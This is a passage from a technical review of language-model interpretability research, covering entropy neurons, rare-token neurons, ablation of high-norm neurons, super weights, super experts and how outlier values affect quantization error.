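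Holding the scale fixed causes errors for other components too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the true effect of subtracting each attention head's output before the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, the two differed by about 49% of the average size of the true effect.

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the division in each normalization layer with division by a constant, one layer at a time. The scale then no longer depends on the length of the residual stream, and the entropy neurons are inactive, which fits the explanation that they work through normalization. The models still predicted text almost as well. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a version that kept normalization and had the same amount of fine-tuning.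 GPT-2 can evidently do without this way of adjusting confidence, at least after some retraining, although the fine-tuning may have produced a substitute.

### When entropy neurons respond

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its mean and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron's high activations slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct, but prevented large losses when the model assigned high probability to a wrong token. In one example, the model incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss. Neuron 3228, the strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2-7B, showed the same pattern.

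Language models can be confident about repeated text because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict that the same token will follow again. Stolfo and colleagues studied this by repeating 100 tokens of web text once. Loss and entropy fell during the second copy. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, and entropy neurons had the largest changes of any neurons in the last layer.

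Neuron 2378 had the strongest effect. Capping its activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy during the second copy by up to 70%, so the extra activation was making the model much less confident. The reduction was smaller, up to 20%, on 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated six-token phrase. Another entropy neuron, 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Confident predictions are riskiest there, because a second "Mr." may not be followed by the same surname as the first.

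The researchers then traced the signal back to the induction heads. When they forced one head in the sixth layer to attend only to the first token, which nearly disables it, neuron 2378's average activation on the repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains almost no information about which token should come next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

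The same averaged output had little effect on the first copy, so the signal from the head isn't enough by itself to activate the neuron. The head also contributes little directly to the neuron's input. Feed-forward layers 9 to 11 and an attention head in layer 12 contribute more, and they probably pass on the head's signal.

### Do entropy neurons suppress copying?

The response to repeated text suggests that entropy neurons may stop a model from copying its context too readily. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that make a false statement and then repeat the start of it for the model to complete. When a prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5 normally completed the repeated sentence with "English", but it copied "Japanese" after mean ablation of 12 entropy neurons.

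Such changes were rare. The table shows how often mean ablation changed the type of answer and how often it caused two kinds of switch to copying. The figures in parentheses are averages for 100 equally sized random sets of other neurons.

| Model | Any change | From stored fact to copying | From neither to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
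| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. The evidence is clearest when the model's answer before ablation matched neither the prompt nor its stored knowledge. Ablating entropy neurons switched more answers from stored facts to copied ones than random ablations did in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B.

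The mechanism predicts small effects. The models always output their most likely token, and an entropy neuron mostly preserves the ranking of tokens by probability, so it could halve the model's confidence in "English" without changing the answer. Measuring how much probability the copied answer gained would be a more sensitive test.

### Does an entropy neuron need a high norm?

The six neurons in GPT-2 small had both a high norm and a low logit variance, so the findings about them don't cover every high-norm neuron in the last layer. A high-norm neuron with a high logit variance could promote or suppress particular tokens. The always-active neurons in *VISIT* may not all be entropy neurons either, since most are in earlier layers, and later layers process their outputs before the final normalization.

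Not every entropy neuron has a high norm. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by logit variance and ρ alone. The selected neurons had longer output vectors than the rest of the layer in GPT-2, but shorter ones in Llama-3-8B. This comparison covered only the output weights, so the Llama-3-8B neurons might still add large vectors to the residual stream, given the rescaling symmetry of gated layers.

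The selection rule therefore affects which entropy neurons are found. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) first kept the quarter of last-layer neurons with the highest norms, then took the ten with the lowest logit variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the first step keeps 3,584 of 14,336 neurons, so a neuron doesn't need an extreme norm to pass. But this step would exclude low-norm entropy neurons like those that Tighidet and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

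Du and colleagues used this rule to compare base models with their post-trained versions, which often differ in confidence. In five comparisons across the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, eight to ten of the ten neurons selected were the same in both versions, and these shared neurons had nearly the same norms and logit variances. Pretraining therefore seems to create entropy neurons, and post-training mostly preserves their output weights.

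Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the neurons' weights but not their activations. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons fire more or less often. Measuring the neurons' activations in both models, or ablating the neurons, would show whether they explain the differences.

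All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

### Token frequency neurons and rare-token neurons

Last-layer neurons can also adjust confidence by acting on the logits directly. A model that knows nothing about the context can do no better than to predict each token according to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move predictions toward or away from that baseline. They defined a direction in logit space as

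v_t = log p_t − average of log p over all tokens

where p_t is the frequency of token t in the training data. They then repeated the mediation experiment, but this time held the component of the logits along v constant instead of the normalization scale. For some last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M, this removed much of the effect on the loss. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons, and found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B as well. They chose them by effect, not by norm.

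One of these neurons, number 417 in Pythia-410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the actual token frequencies. The researchers think this happens because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

Later work looked for neurons that strongly affect rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) ranked the last-layer neurons of Pythia-410M by how much mean ablation changed the loss on less common words. About 1.7% of the neurons had a larger effect than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. This group was absent early in training and emerged gradually. The same researchers' follow-up on larger Pythia and GPT-2 models, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), found a similar group of about 1% of neurons for rare tokens, but none for common tokens.

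These rare-token neurons may include entropy neurons. Flattening the probabilities changes the loss most on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In the toy example, the loss changed by 2.23 for the least likely token and 0.43 for the most likely. A neuron that regulates confidence in general could therefore appear to specialize in rare tokens. Ranking by the absolute change in loss also groups neurons that improve predictions of rare tokens with neurons that worsen them.

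Neither paper reports the neurons' weight norms, but *Distributed Specialization* offers a hint. The researchers multiplied each group's weight matrix by its own transpose and found that the product's eigenvalues had a heavier tail for rare-token neurons than for random ones. They interpret this as a sign of specialization. However, the calculation doesn't adjust for row length, and when the rows are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared row norms. A few unusually long rows could therefore produce the same heavy tail.

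## What happens to perplexity when high-norm neurons are removed?

In several Llama models, removing five early-layer neurons raises perplexity from single digits to between about 100 and 11,000. Those neurons were chosen by activation rather than by weight norm, and other striking results come from removing single weights or residual dimensions. No published study appears to rank feed-forward neurons by weight norm, remove the top ones, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. Nearly all the evidence concerns early layers. Mean ablation of last-layer entropy neurons rarely changes a model's answer.

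### The closest test by weight norm

The closest test is a control experiment in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly studies "keystone neurons", small sets of units that stay strongly active across four kinds of task and whose removal stops the model from working. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keystone set has 1,077 units, about 0.08% of the total. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of high-norm units instead. This raised perplexity from 12.56 to 16.52 on WikiText-2 and from 12.42 to 14.55 on C4, and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 75.7% to 45.2%.

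In this model, high-norm units therefore matter much less than keystone units, but probably more than random ones. In six other models, removing random units lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The result doesn't isolate high-norm neurons, because Ji and colleagues count every row or column of any weight matrix as a unit, including those in attention. A neuron's gate row and up row are therefore separate units. The 1,077 units also far outnumber the few extreme outliers in a typical plot of norms.

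Removal experiments have had better controls when the neurons were chosen by something other than norm. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M, chosen because their activations match those of neurons in GPT-2. Setting them to zero raised perplexity sharply compared with five random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that similar "universal" neurons in GPT-2 medium tend to have large norms for their layer, so the result is indirect evidence that neurons with fairly large norms tend to be important. It is weak evidence about extreme outliers, since the set contains 7% of the model's neurons.

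### Removing five neurons, or all but five

In *House of Cards*, Jaehoon Oh and two colleagues at Samsung gave each model its start-of-text token and found the layer where massive activations first arise. They picked the five neurons with the most extreme activations there and set their gate and up rows to zero, which makes the neurons' activations zero on every token. They also did the reverse, keeping those five neurons and removing all the others in the layer (14,331 of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B).

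| Model | WikiText perplexity, unchanged | Five neurons removed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,135.81 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | 1.41 | 1,785.56 | 2.47 |

Removing the five neurons lowered average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests to 38–39% in all three models, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. The five neurons evidently do the only work in this layer that the rest of the model needs. Oh and colleagues go further and infer that pretraining concentrates on these weights, but their experiment covers only one layer, so it doesn't support a claim about pretraining as a whole.

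Other models respond differently:

- In the Llama models, accuracy drops noticeably after the removal of only three neurons. Keeping a single neuron in the layer is almost enough to preserve accuracy in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the models with at least 70 billion need about 30.
- Mistral-7B breaks down after the removal of five neurons.
- Mixtral-8x7B declines considerably after the removal of 50, but keeps working to some extent.
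- Phi-3-medium is much more robust than Phi-3-mini. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout combined with longer training made it less dependent on a few neurons.
- Gemma 2 models lose almost nothing, even when the researchers remove every neuron in the layer.

The Gemma 2 result can't show that the model's first-token neurons are useless, because the whole layer was dispensable. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much one layer can write. Its massive activations therefore build up over many layers, and the other layers can supply most of the signal. The massive activations themselves do matter: when Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity rose more than twelvefold.

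### Removing a single weight

Yu and colleagues set only one weight in Llama-7B to zero, the "super weight" in the third layer's down projection. They compared the result with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 |
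| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 |

This is strong evidence that a weight's size predicts its importance poorly. The super weight matters so much because it multiplies one of the largest activations in the model.

Without the super weight, Llama-7B gives too much probability to very common tokens. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a period rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the top choice of the model without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%.

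After the super weight was removed, restoring the massive activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy but reversed much less of the rise in perplexity. On WikiText-2, removing the super weight raised the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) by 5.36 nats, and restoring the massive activation lowered it by only 0.52 nats, about 10% of the increase. The share was also about 10% on C4. By this measure, most of the damage comes from something other than the missing massive activation.

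Removing the super weight is very harmful even though it shrinks the massive activation by only 75%, whereas Raman and colleagues shrank the spike in Llama-3.2-3B more than thirteenfold with little effect. The direction of the vector may explain part of the difference. Suppose a token's two largest values are 400 and −200. Dividing both by 13 leaves their direction unchanged, so the token's vector is almost the same after normalization. Reducing only the first value by 75% turns the vector by about 37°. Removing a neuron's whole spike is more like dividing both values, while removing one entry of its down column, such as the super weight, is more like reducing only the first.

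### Harmless alone, fatal together

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, chose units by their sensitivity to noise. They took a 30-token text, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and measured the average change in each unit's output. They then set the most sensitive units to zero, one after another, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three units was enough to raise perplexity from 10.2 to about 22,400. Across 21 models, most of the critical units were outputs of the down projection.

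For two Llama models in which the search found four critical units, Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Units set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the damage from removing each neuron added up, removing all four from the 1B model would raise the loss by about 0.09 nats and give a perplexity of 19.6. The loss actually rose by 11.4 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,256. Both damaged models do worse than that because they put their probability on the wrong tokens.

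The units that Qin and colleagues call neurons are almost certainly residual dimensions. The researchers don't state this outright, but they define a unit by its activation and describe the down projection as mapping back to the model's embedding space, so each output of that matrix is a value on one residual dimension. Setting an output to zero deletes everything that the layer's neurons write to that dimension.

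The paper's neuron counts don't help settle the matter. The paper reports more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, but the model has only about 2.4 million hidden units and about 7 million outputs across all its linear layers. The total may count each output separately at every token position.

### What the collapse implies about redundancy

The four outputs seem to compensate for one another, so each looks dispensable when removed alone, as duplicate neurons do. Testing every pair is impractical because Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, which form 8.6 billion pairs.

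Normalization may explain the sudden collapse. Suppose four outputs each add 200 to the same residual dimension of the first token, and the rest of that token's vector has a length of 10. The rest is then about 1% of the total length. Removing three outputs raises that to only 5%, so the normalized vector hardly changes. Removing the fourth leaves only the rest of the vector, so the signal that later attention heads rely on is gone.

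Yu and colleagues' list of super weights shows that this arrangement occurs in real models. They removed each super weight and searched again until the massive activations had mostly disappeared, so their method also finds backups. In OLMo-7B, four neurons in different layers have super weights that write to residual dimension 269. In Llama-30B, three neurons write to dimension 5633. In Phi-3-mini, two neurons in different layers write to the same three dimensions.

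Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical outputs by various factors instead of removing them:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the outputs does far less damage than removing them, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. This fits the normalization explanation, since a large negative value also dominates the vector. The jump in perplexity between 0.5 and 0.3 is harder to explain this way. Perhaps a weaker output in one layer fails to trigger the next layer's contribution.

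Qin and colleagues argue against a role for normalization. They report that masking the outputs changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer, and that removing any single normalization layer didn't prevent the collapse. A change of exactly zero is implausible for activations in a model that has just collapsed, so the measurement may have covered the learned scales, which masking can't alter. The removal test is also limited, because it leaves all the other normalization layers in place.

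### Why do ten neurons matter so little in one study and five so much in another?

Qin and colleagues also masked the most sensitive outputs of the gate and up projections. Each of these outputs does correspond to a neuron, because setting it to zero makes the neuron's activation zero. The random sets in the table contain only up-projection outputs, and the figures are averages over 100 sets.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Random 10 | Random 1,000 |
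|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307.4 | 17.9 | 112.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 497.6 | 13.5 | 24.7 |

The paper's table for random gate outputs repeats the top-ranked figures exactly, so it can't serve as a control.

Qin and colleagues call the damage from removing the top-ranked neurons mild, whereas *House of Cards* describes the effect of removing five neurons as a complete disruption. Part of the disagreement is about scale. Removing the top ten neurons from Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity to 73.6, which is four times the original but small next to a millionfold rise. Removing ten random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the top ten raised the model's loss by 1.4 nats, compared with 2.9 nats for the five neurons in Llama-3-8B.

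The selection rules also differ. *House of Cards* ranks neurons in the layer that creates the massive activation, using the start-of-text token. A ranking by sensitivity to noise places neurons whose output varies higher, so a neuron that gives nearly the same large response to any first token could rank low even if the model depends on it.

Redundancy could then explain the results in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity changes no further between removing the top 10 neurons and the top 100, but reaches 497.6 when the top 1,000 are removed. The top 10 may include one important neuron but not its backup, whereas the five neurons that *House of Cards* removed from Llama-3-8B include both 2427 and 198, which other searches also found together. Removing the two leading neurons of Llama-3.2-3B separately and then together would test this idea.

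The models also differ in size and training, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with method.

Large random sets of neurons are a poor baseline for these comparisons. For 1,000 random neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation was 191 and the average was 113, so a few sets must have done far more damage than the rest. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports the same problem in another model. There, a few random sets contained neurons that the model depended on, and the spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. A researcher testing high-norm neurons should therefore report the result for every random set, not only the average.

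### Super experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a handful of experts produce the massive activations in these models. They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

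- The largest value in its down-projection output is in the top 0.5% for the model.
- That value is more than a tenth of the largest such value for any expert.
- The expert is in one of the layers where massive activations form.

The rule selects whole experts by the size of their output, so it doesn't use weight norms or single out neurons.

| Model | Super experts removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy |
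|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6% → 1.8% |

Removing random experts changed perplexity by no more than 0.03 in any of these models. Su and colleagues confirmed that the massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B disappear when all three of its super experts are removed. They are in consecutive layers, and each adds to the value that the previous one wrote. Some experts in the last layers also have extreme outputs, but they don't contribute to the massive activations, and Su and colleagues consider them less important.

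*House of Cards* found neuron 7310 in Mixtral's super expert. Perhaps only a few of the expert's neurons are essential, but the experiment can't show this because it removes all 14,336 of them.

A model doesn't necessarily use its super experts often. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), some removals of a model's least-used experts included super experts. Two versions of a Qwen model collapsed after losing half their experts, so the researchers repeated the removal on both, sparing the super experts and removing the same number of other experts instead. The same control would suit high-norm neurons because it keeps the amount removed constant.

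### What perplexity misses

The rise in perplexity is an unreliable guide to how badly a model has failed at its tasks:

| Removal | Added loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all but five neurons in one layer | 0.57 | 73.0% → 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, all but five neurons in one layer | 0.26 | 80.1% → 59.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, three super experts | 1.93 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten super experts | 0.44 | 75.6% → 1.8% |
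| Qwen3-8B, 126 keystone units | 0.41 | 82.1% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high-norm units | 0.27 | 75.7% → 45.2% |

The added loss is calculated from WikiText perplexity. The last two accuracies are for MMLU, and the others are averages over several tests that differ between studies.

Much of the mismatch probably comes from how each test works. A perplexity test gives the model the correct text up to each token, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. A model that writes its own answer has to continue from its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of reasoning, in which small errors can accumulate. A score of zero on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, means that the model no longer produces a usable answer. The tests in *House of Cards* only compare the probabilities of given answers, so a model can score on them without being able to write a usable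 answer itself.

Ji and colleagues checked whether the keystone units supply a constant by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write answers with the units' activations replaced. They used either each unit's average over a response or its value on the first generated token. Accuracy fell to zero on all four tests either way, and they conclude that the model needs the exact value on each token. This seems to conflict with the finding that setting massive activations to their average does no harm. But both replacement values come from generated tokens, so if the replacement also covered the start of the prompt, any unit with a special value there would have received the wrong constant. The keystone units also include parts of the attention matrices, where a constant may be harmful for unrelated reasons.

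### Are newer models less fragile?

Llama-7B, from 2023, fails when one weight is removed, but Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024, still works when any one of its four critical outputs is masked. Masking an output removes the contribution of every weight that feeds it, so none of those weights is likely to be essential on its own. The newer model still depends on the four outputs as a group, because masking all of them makes it fail.

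Models of the same period also differ in robustness. Gemma 2 and Phi-3-medium withstood the removal of their most active first-token neurons, while Llama-3-70B and Phi-3-mini did not. Removing keystone units raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 13.6 to 879 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 15.7 to 23.7 in the newer Qwen3-8B. Both models scored zero on every task afterwards, so Qwen3-8B's smaller rise doesn't mean it is more robust in use.

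The newest models in these perplexity comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, still depend on a very small share of their units. However, researchers selected those units by activation, and nobody has reported whether the units have unusual weight norms.

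## How do high-norm neurons affect quantization error?

High-norm neurons make a model harder to quantize mainly because some of them feed very large activations into the down projection. A large activation does more harm when more numbers share its quantization scale. In Llama-2-7B, 8-bit quantization does serious damage when all tokens share one scale for their activations, but very little when each token has its own. Long weight vectors are usually a smaller problem, because giving each row of a weight matrix its own scale confines most of the damage to that row.

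Quantization researchers usually select layers, tokens or single weights by the size of their values, rather than selecting neurons by weight norm. The link between these large values and high-norm neurons is clearest in Llama-2-7B, where neuron 7890 has gate and up rows with exceptionally large norms and also produces the large activation on the first token.

### Rounding and the step size

Quantization stores each number in a few bits, usually 4 or 8 instead of 16. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a number by a step size s, rounds to the nearest integer, and multiplies by s again when the model needs the value:

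q = round(x / s), x̂ = s × q, with s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. In this symmetric version, 4-bit integers run from −7 to 7 and 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. The largest value in the set determines the step, and any value less than half a step from zero rounds to zero.

Suppose the ordinary weights in a matrix follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the largest is 0.08. In 4-bit quantization, the step between levels is 0.08 / 7 = 0.0114, and about 22% of the weights round to zero. If the matrix also has one entry of 0.8 that shares their scale, the step rises to 0.114. Half a step is then 2.86 standard deviations of the ordinary weights, so about 99.6% of them round to zero. The large entry is stored exactly because it is the maximum.

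With 8 bits, the same outlier gives a step of 0.8 / 127 = 0.0063, which is smaller than the 4-bit step without the outlier. An outlier that causes neighbouring weights to round to zero at 4 bits can therefore be harmless at 8 bits.

### How many weights share a scale

The gate projection of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 rows of 4,096 weights. The choice of scale determines how many of them one large entry can affect:

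| Scale | Weights that share it |
|---|---|
| Per tensor (the whole matrix) | about 45 million |
| Per row, often called "per channel" | 4,096 |
| Per group within a row | often 64 or 128 |

For activations, a per-tensor scale covers every token that the model processes together, while a per-token scale covers one token's vector.

If the entry of 0.8 is in one gate row and each row has its own scale, the other 11,007 rows keep their step of 0.0114. Only the row containing that entry loses its small weights, and only because the entry is so much larger than the rest of the row. A row whose entries are all five times the usual size has a standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum of 0.4 and a step of 0.057, so about 22% of its weights round to zero, as in any other row. Under a per-tensor scale, the same row would cause about 85% of the ordinary weights to round to zero.

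Within a row, then, the norm matters less than how large the biggest weight is relative to a typical one. The usual measure is the crest factor, the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. In this example, the crest factor is 4 for the ordinary weights and about 34 for the 4,096-weight row containing the 0.8 entry.

In the down projection, a scale per row doesn't isolate a neuron, because in PyTorch's layout the rows are residual dimensions and each neuron is a column. A large entry in neuron 7890's column therefore coarsens the scale for the other 11,007 neurons' weights in the same row. A column that has a large norm because all its entries are five times the usual size does less harm. Its entry in each row is about 0.1, which barely exceeds the row's next-largest entry of 0.08.

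A high-norm neuron can therefore cause error through three of its parts, and different settings expose each one:

| Part of the neuron | Setting that exposes it | What contains the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Long gate and up rows | Quantized weights with one scale per matrix | A scale per row |
| Large entry in the down column | Quantized weights with a scale per matrix, per row or per large group | Small groups, or 16-bit storage for that entry |
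| Large activation entering the down projection | Quantized activations, especially with one scale for all tokens | A scale per token |

Weight-only quantization leaves the large activation at its original precision. The neuron's output can also increase quantization error in later layers, because the massive activation stays in the residual stream and enters their inputs.

### Activation spikes in 8-bit models

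In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) recorded the largest input to every linear layer over 512 samples of web text. In gated models, the down projections of some early and late layers received extreme values, which the paper calls activation spikes. Ungated models had no comparable spikes there, even though their residual streams also contained very large values. The spikes occurred on only a couple of tokens, such as the start-of-text marker and the first line break or apostrophe. Later copies of the same token produced ordinary activations.

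They then ranked the linear layers by how far the most extreme token's scale exceeded the median token's, and quantized the inputs of only four layers at a time. The table gives the resulting perplexity:

| Model | Unquantized | Four most extreme layers | Four middle layers | Four least extreme layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.37 | 11.77 | 7.38 | 7.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.84 | 15.09 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
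| Mistral-7B | 8.35 | 69.45 | 8.35 | 8.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.85 | 85.83 | 10.94 | 10.87 |

Nearly all the damage from quantization comes from a few layers. The Llama-3.2-3B example from Raman and colleagues shows why. No input to the down projection exceeded 5.09 in magnitude, apart from the spike of −499.25 and a second value of −37.09. With a single 8-bit scale, the step is 499.25 / 127 = 3.93, so on every token, activations below about 2 in magnitude round to zero.

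Giving each token its own activation scale prevents most of this error. Yang and colleagues used one scale for all tokens and found that 8-bit quantization of weights and activations raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.27 to 8.63. Yu and colleagues used per-token scales and saw a rise from 5.47 to only 5.58. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Yang and colleagues also report a negligible loss of accuracy when they switched to per-token scales. With per-token scales, the spike reduces the precision of only its own token's activations, and later layers use that token mainly as a constant.

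### Holding out one activation

Even with per-token scales, a massive activation can cause error in the layers that read it from the residual stream. To measure this, Yu and colleagues replaced the massive activation with the median value before rounding and restored the original in 16 bits afterwards. Weights and activations were otherwise in 8 bits. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, one activation held out | Share of the increase removed |
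|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

In the OLMo models, a single massive activation accounts for most of the damage from quantization. Leaving the massive activation unquantized helps little in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, but quantization also does little damage to those models. Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's normalization layers have learned gains that shrink the massive activation before it reaches later layers. OLMo's normalization layers have no adjustable gains.

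This explanation is less convincing for Llama-2-7B, where the massive activation still dominates the first token's vector after normalization. A more likely reason is that losing the other values on that token does little harm to the model's performance.

### Large weights at 4 bits

The super weight can set a coarse quantization scale for its neighbours, and the model also depends on quantization preserving the super weight's own value. Some weights in Llama-7B are larger than the super weight, so it doesn't always determine the quantization step size.

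Yu and colleagues tested 4-bit weights with scales shared by square blocks. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Model | 16-bit | Blocks of 8 × 8 | Blocks of 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 69.59% | 66.19% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.09% | 71.86% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 74.93% | 73.88% |

Larger blocks save storage because the model needs fewer scales, but each outlier affects more weights. Yu and colleagues clipped all the outlying weights, quantized, and then restored the super weight in 16 bits, which made accuracy fall more slowly as blocks grew. Clipping the other outliers also makes the quantization step finer for the remaining weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the super weight.

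Two established methods protect super weights without specifically targeting them. AWQ multiplies important weight channels by a factor before rounding, and in Llama-7B it enlarges the super weight twelvefold. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of values, which include the super weights, in 16 bits.

Evenly spaced quantization steps are part of why outlier weights increase error. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, used a clustering algorithm to replace each matrix's weights with only 16 to 64 shared values fitted to those weights. Without retraining, perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 8.64 to 9.08. Clustering can give an outlier its own value without spreading the other values further apart.

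### When a scale per row fails

Large weights can also ruin 8-bit quantization when no single neuron is responsible, as in Llama-3-70B. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, found weights above 90 in its early layers, while the largest weight in the corresponding matrix of Llama-3-8B was about 0.05. Quantizing the weights with one scale per row reduced average accuracy to 45.4%, and a fix restored it to 73.4%, matching the original model. Keeping the activations in 16 bits did not prevent the drop.

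The large entries lie along a few columns of the attention, gate and up matrices. Each column corresponds to one residual dimension, which many neurons read, so many rows contain an outlier. In a row whose largest weight is 93, the 8-bit step is 0.73, so all weights of ordinary size round to zero. Qin solved the problem by giving each group of 1,024 weights its own scale in 15 of the model's 560 matrices, all in the first, second and fourth blocks.

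These neurons need not compute anything unusual, despite their very large stored norms. Qin's other fix multiplies each column of weights by a factor and divides the matching input by the same factor, so that the largest weight and the largest input become equal. In an attention matrix of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this reduced weights of 60 to 80 to less than 2. The balanced value is the square root of the product of the original largest weight and largest input, so the inputs on those dimensions must have been below about 0.07. The large weights were compensating for small inputs, much as they do in a row that reads from a dimension with a small normalization gain.

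### Which layers fail with 4-bit activations?

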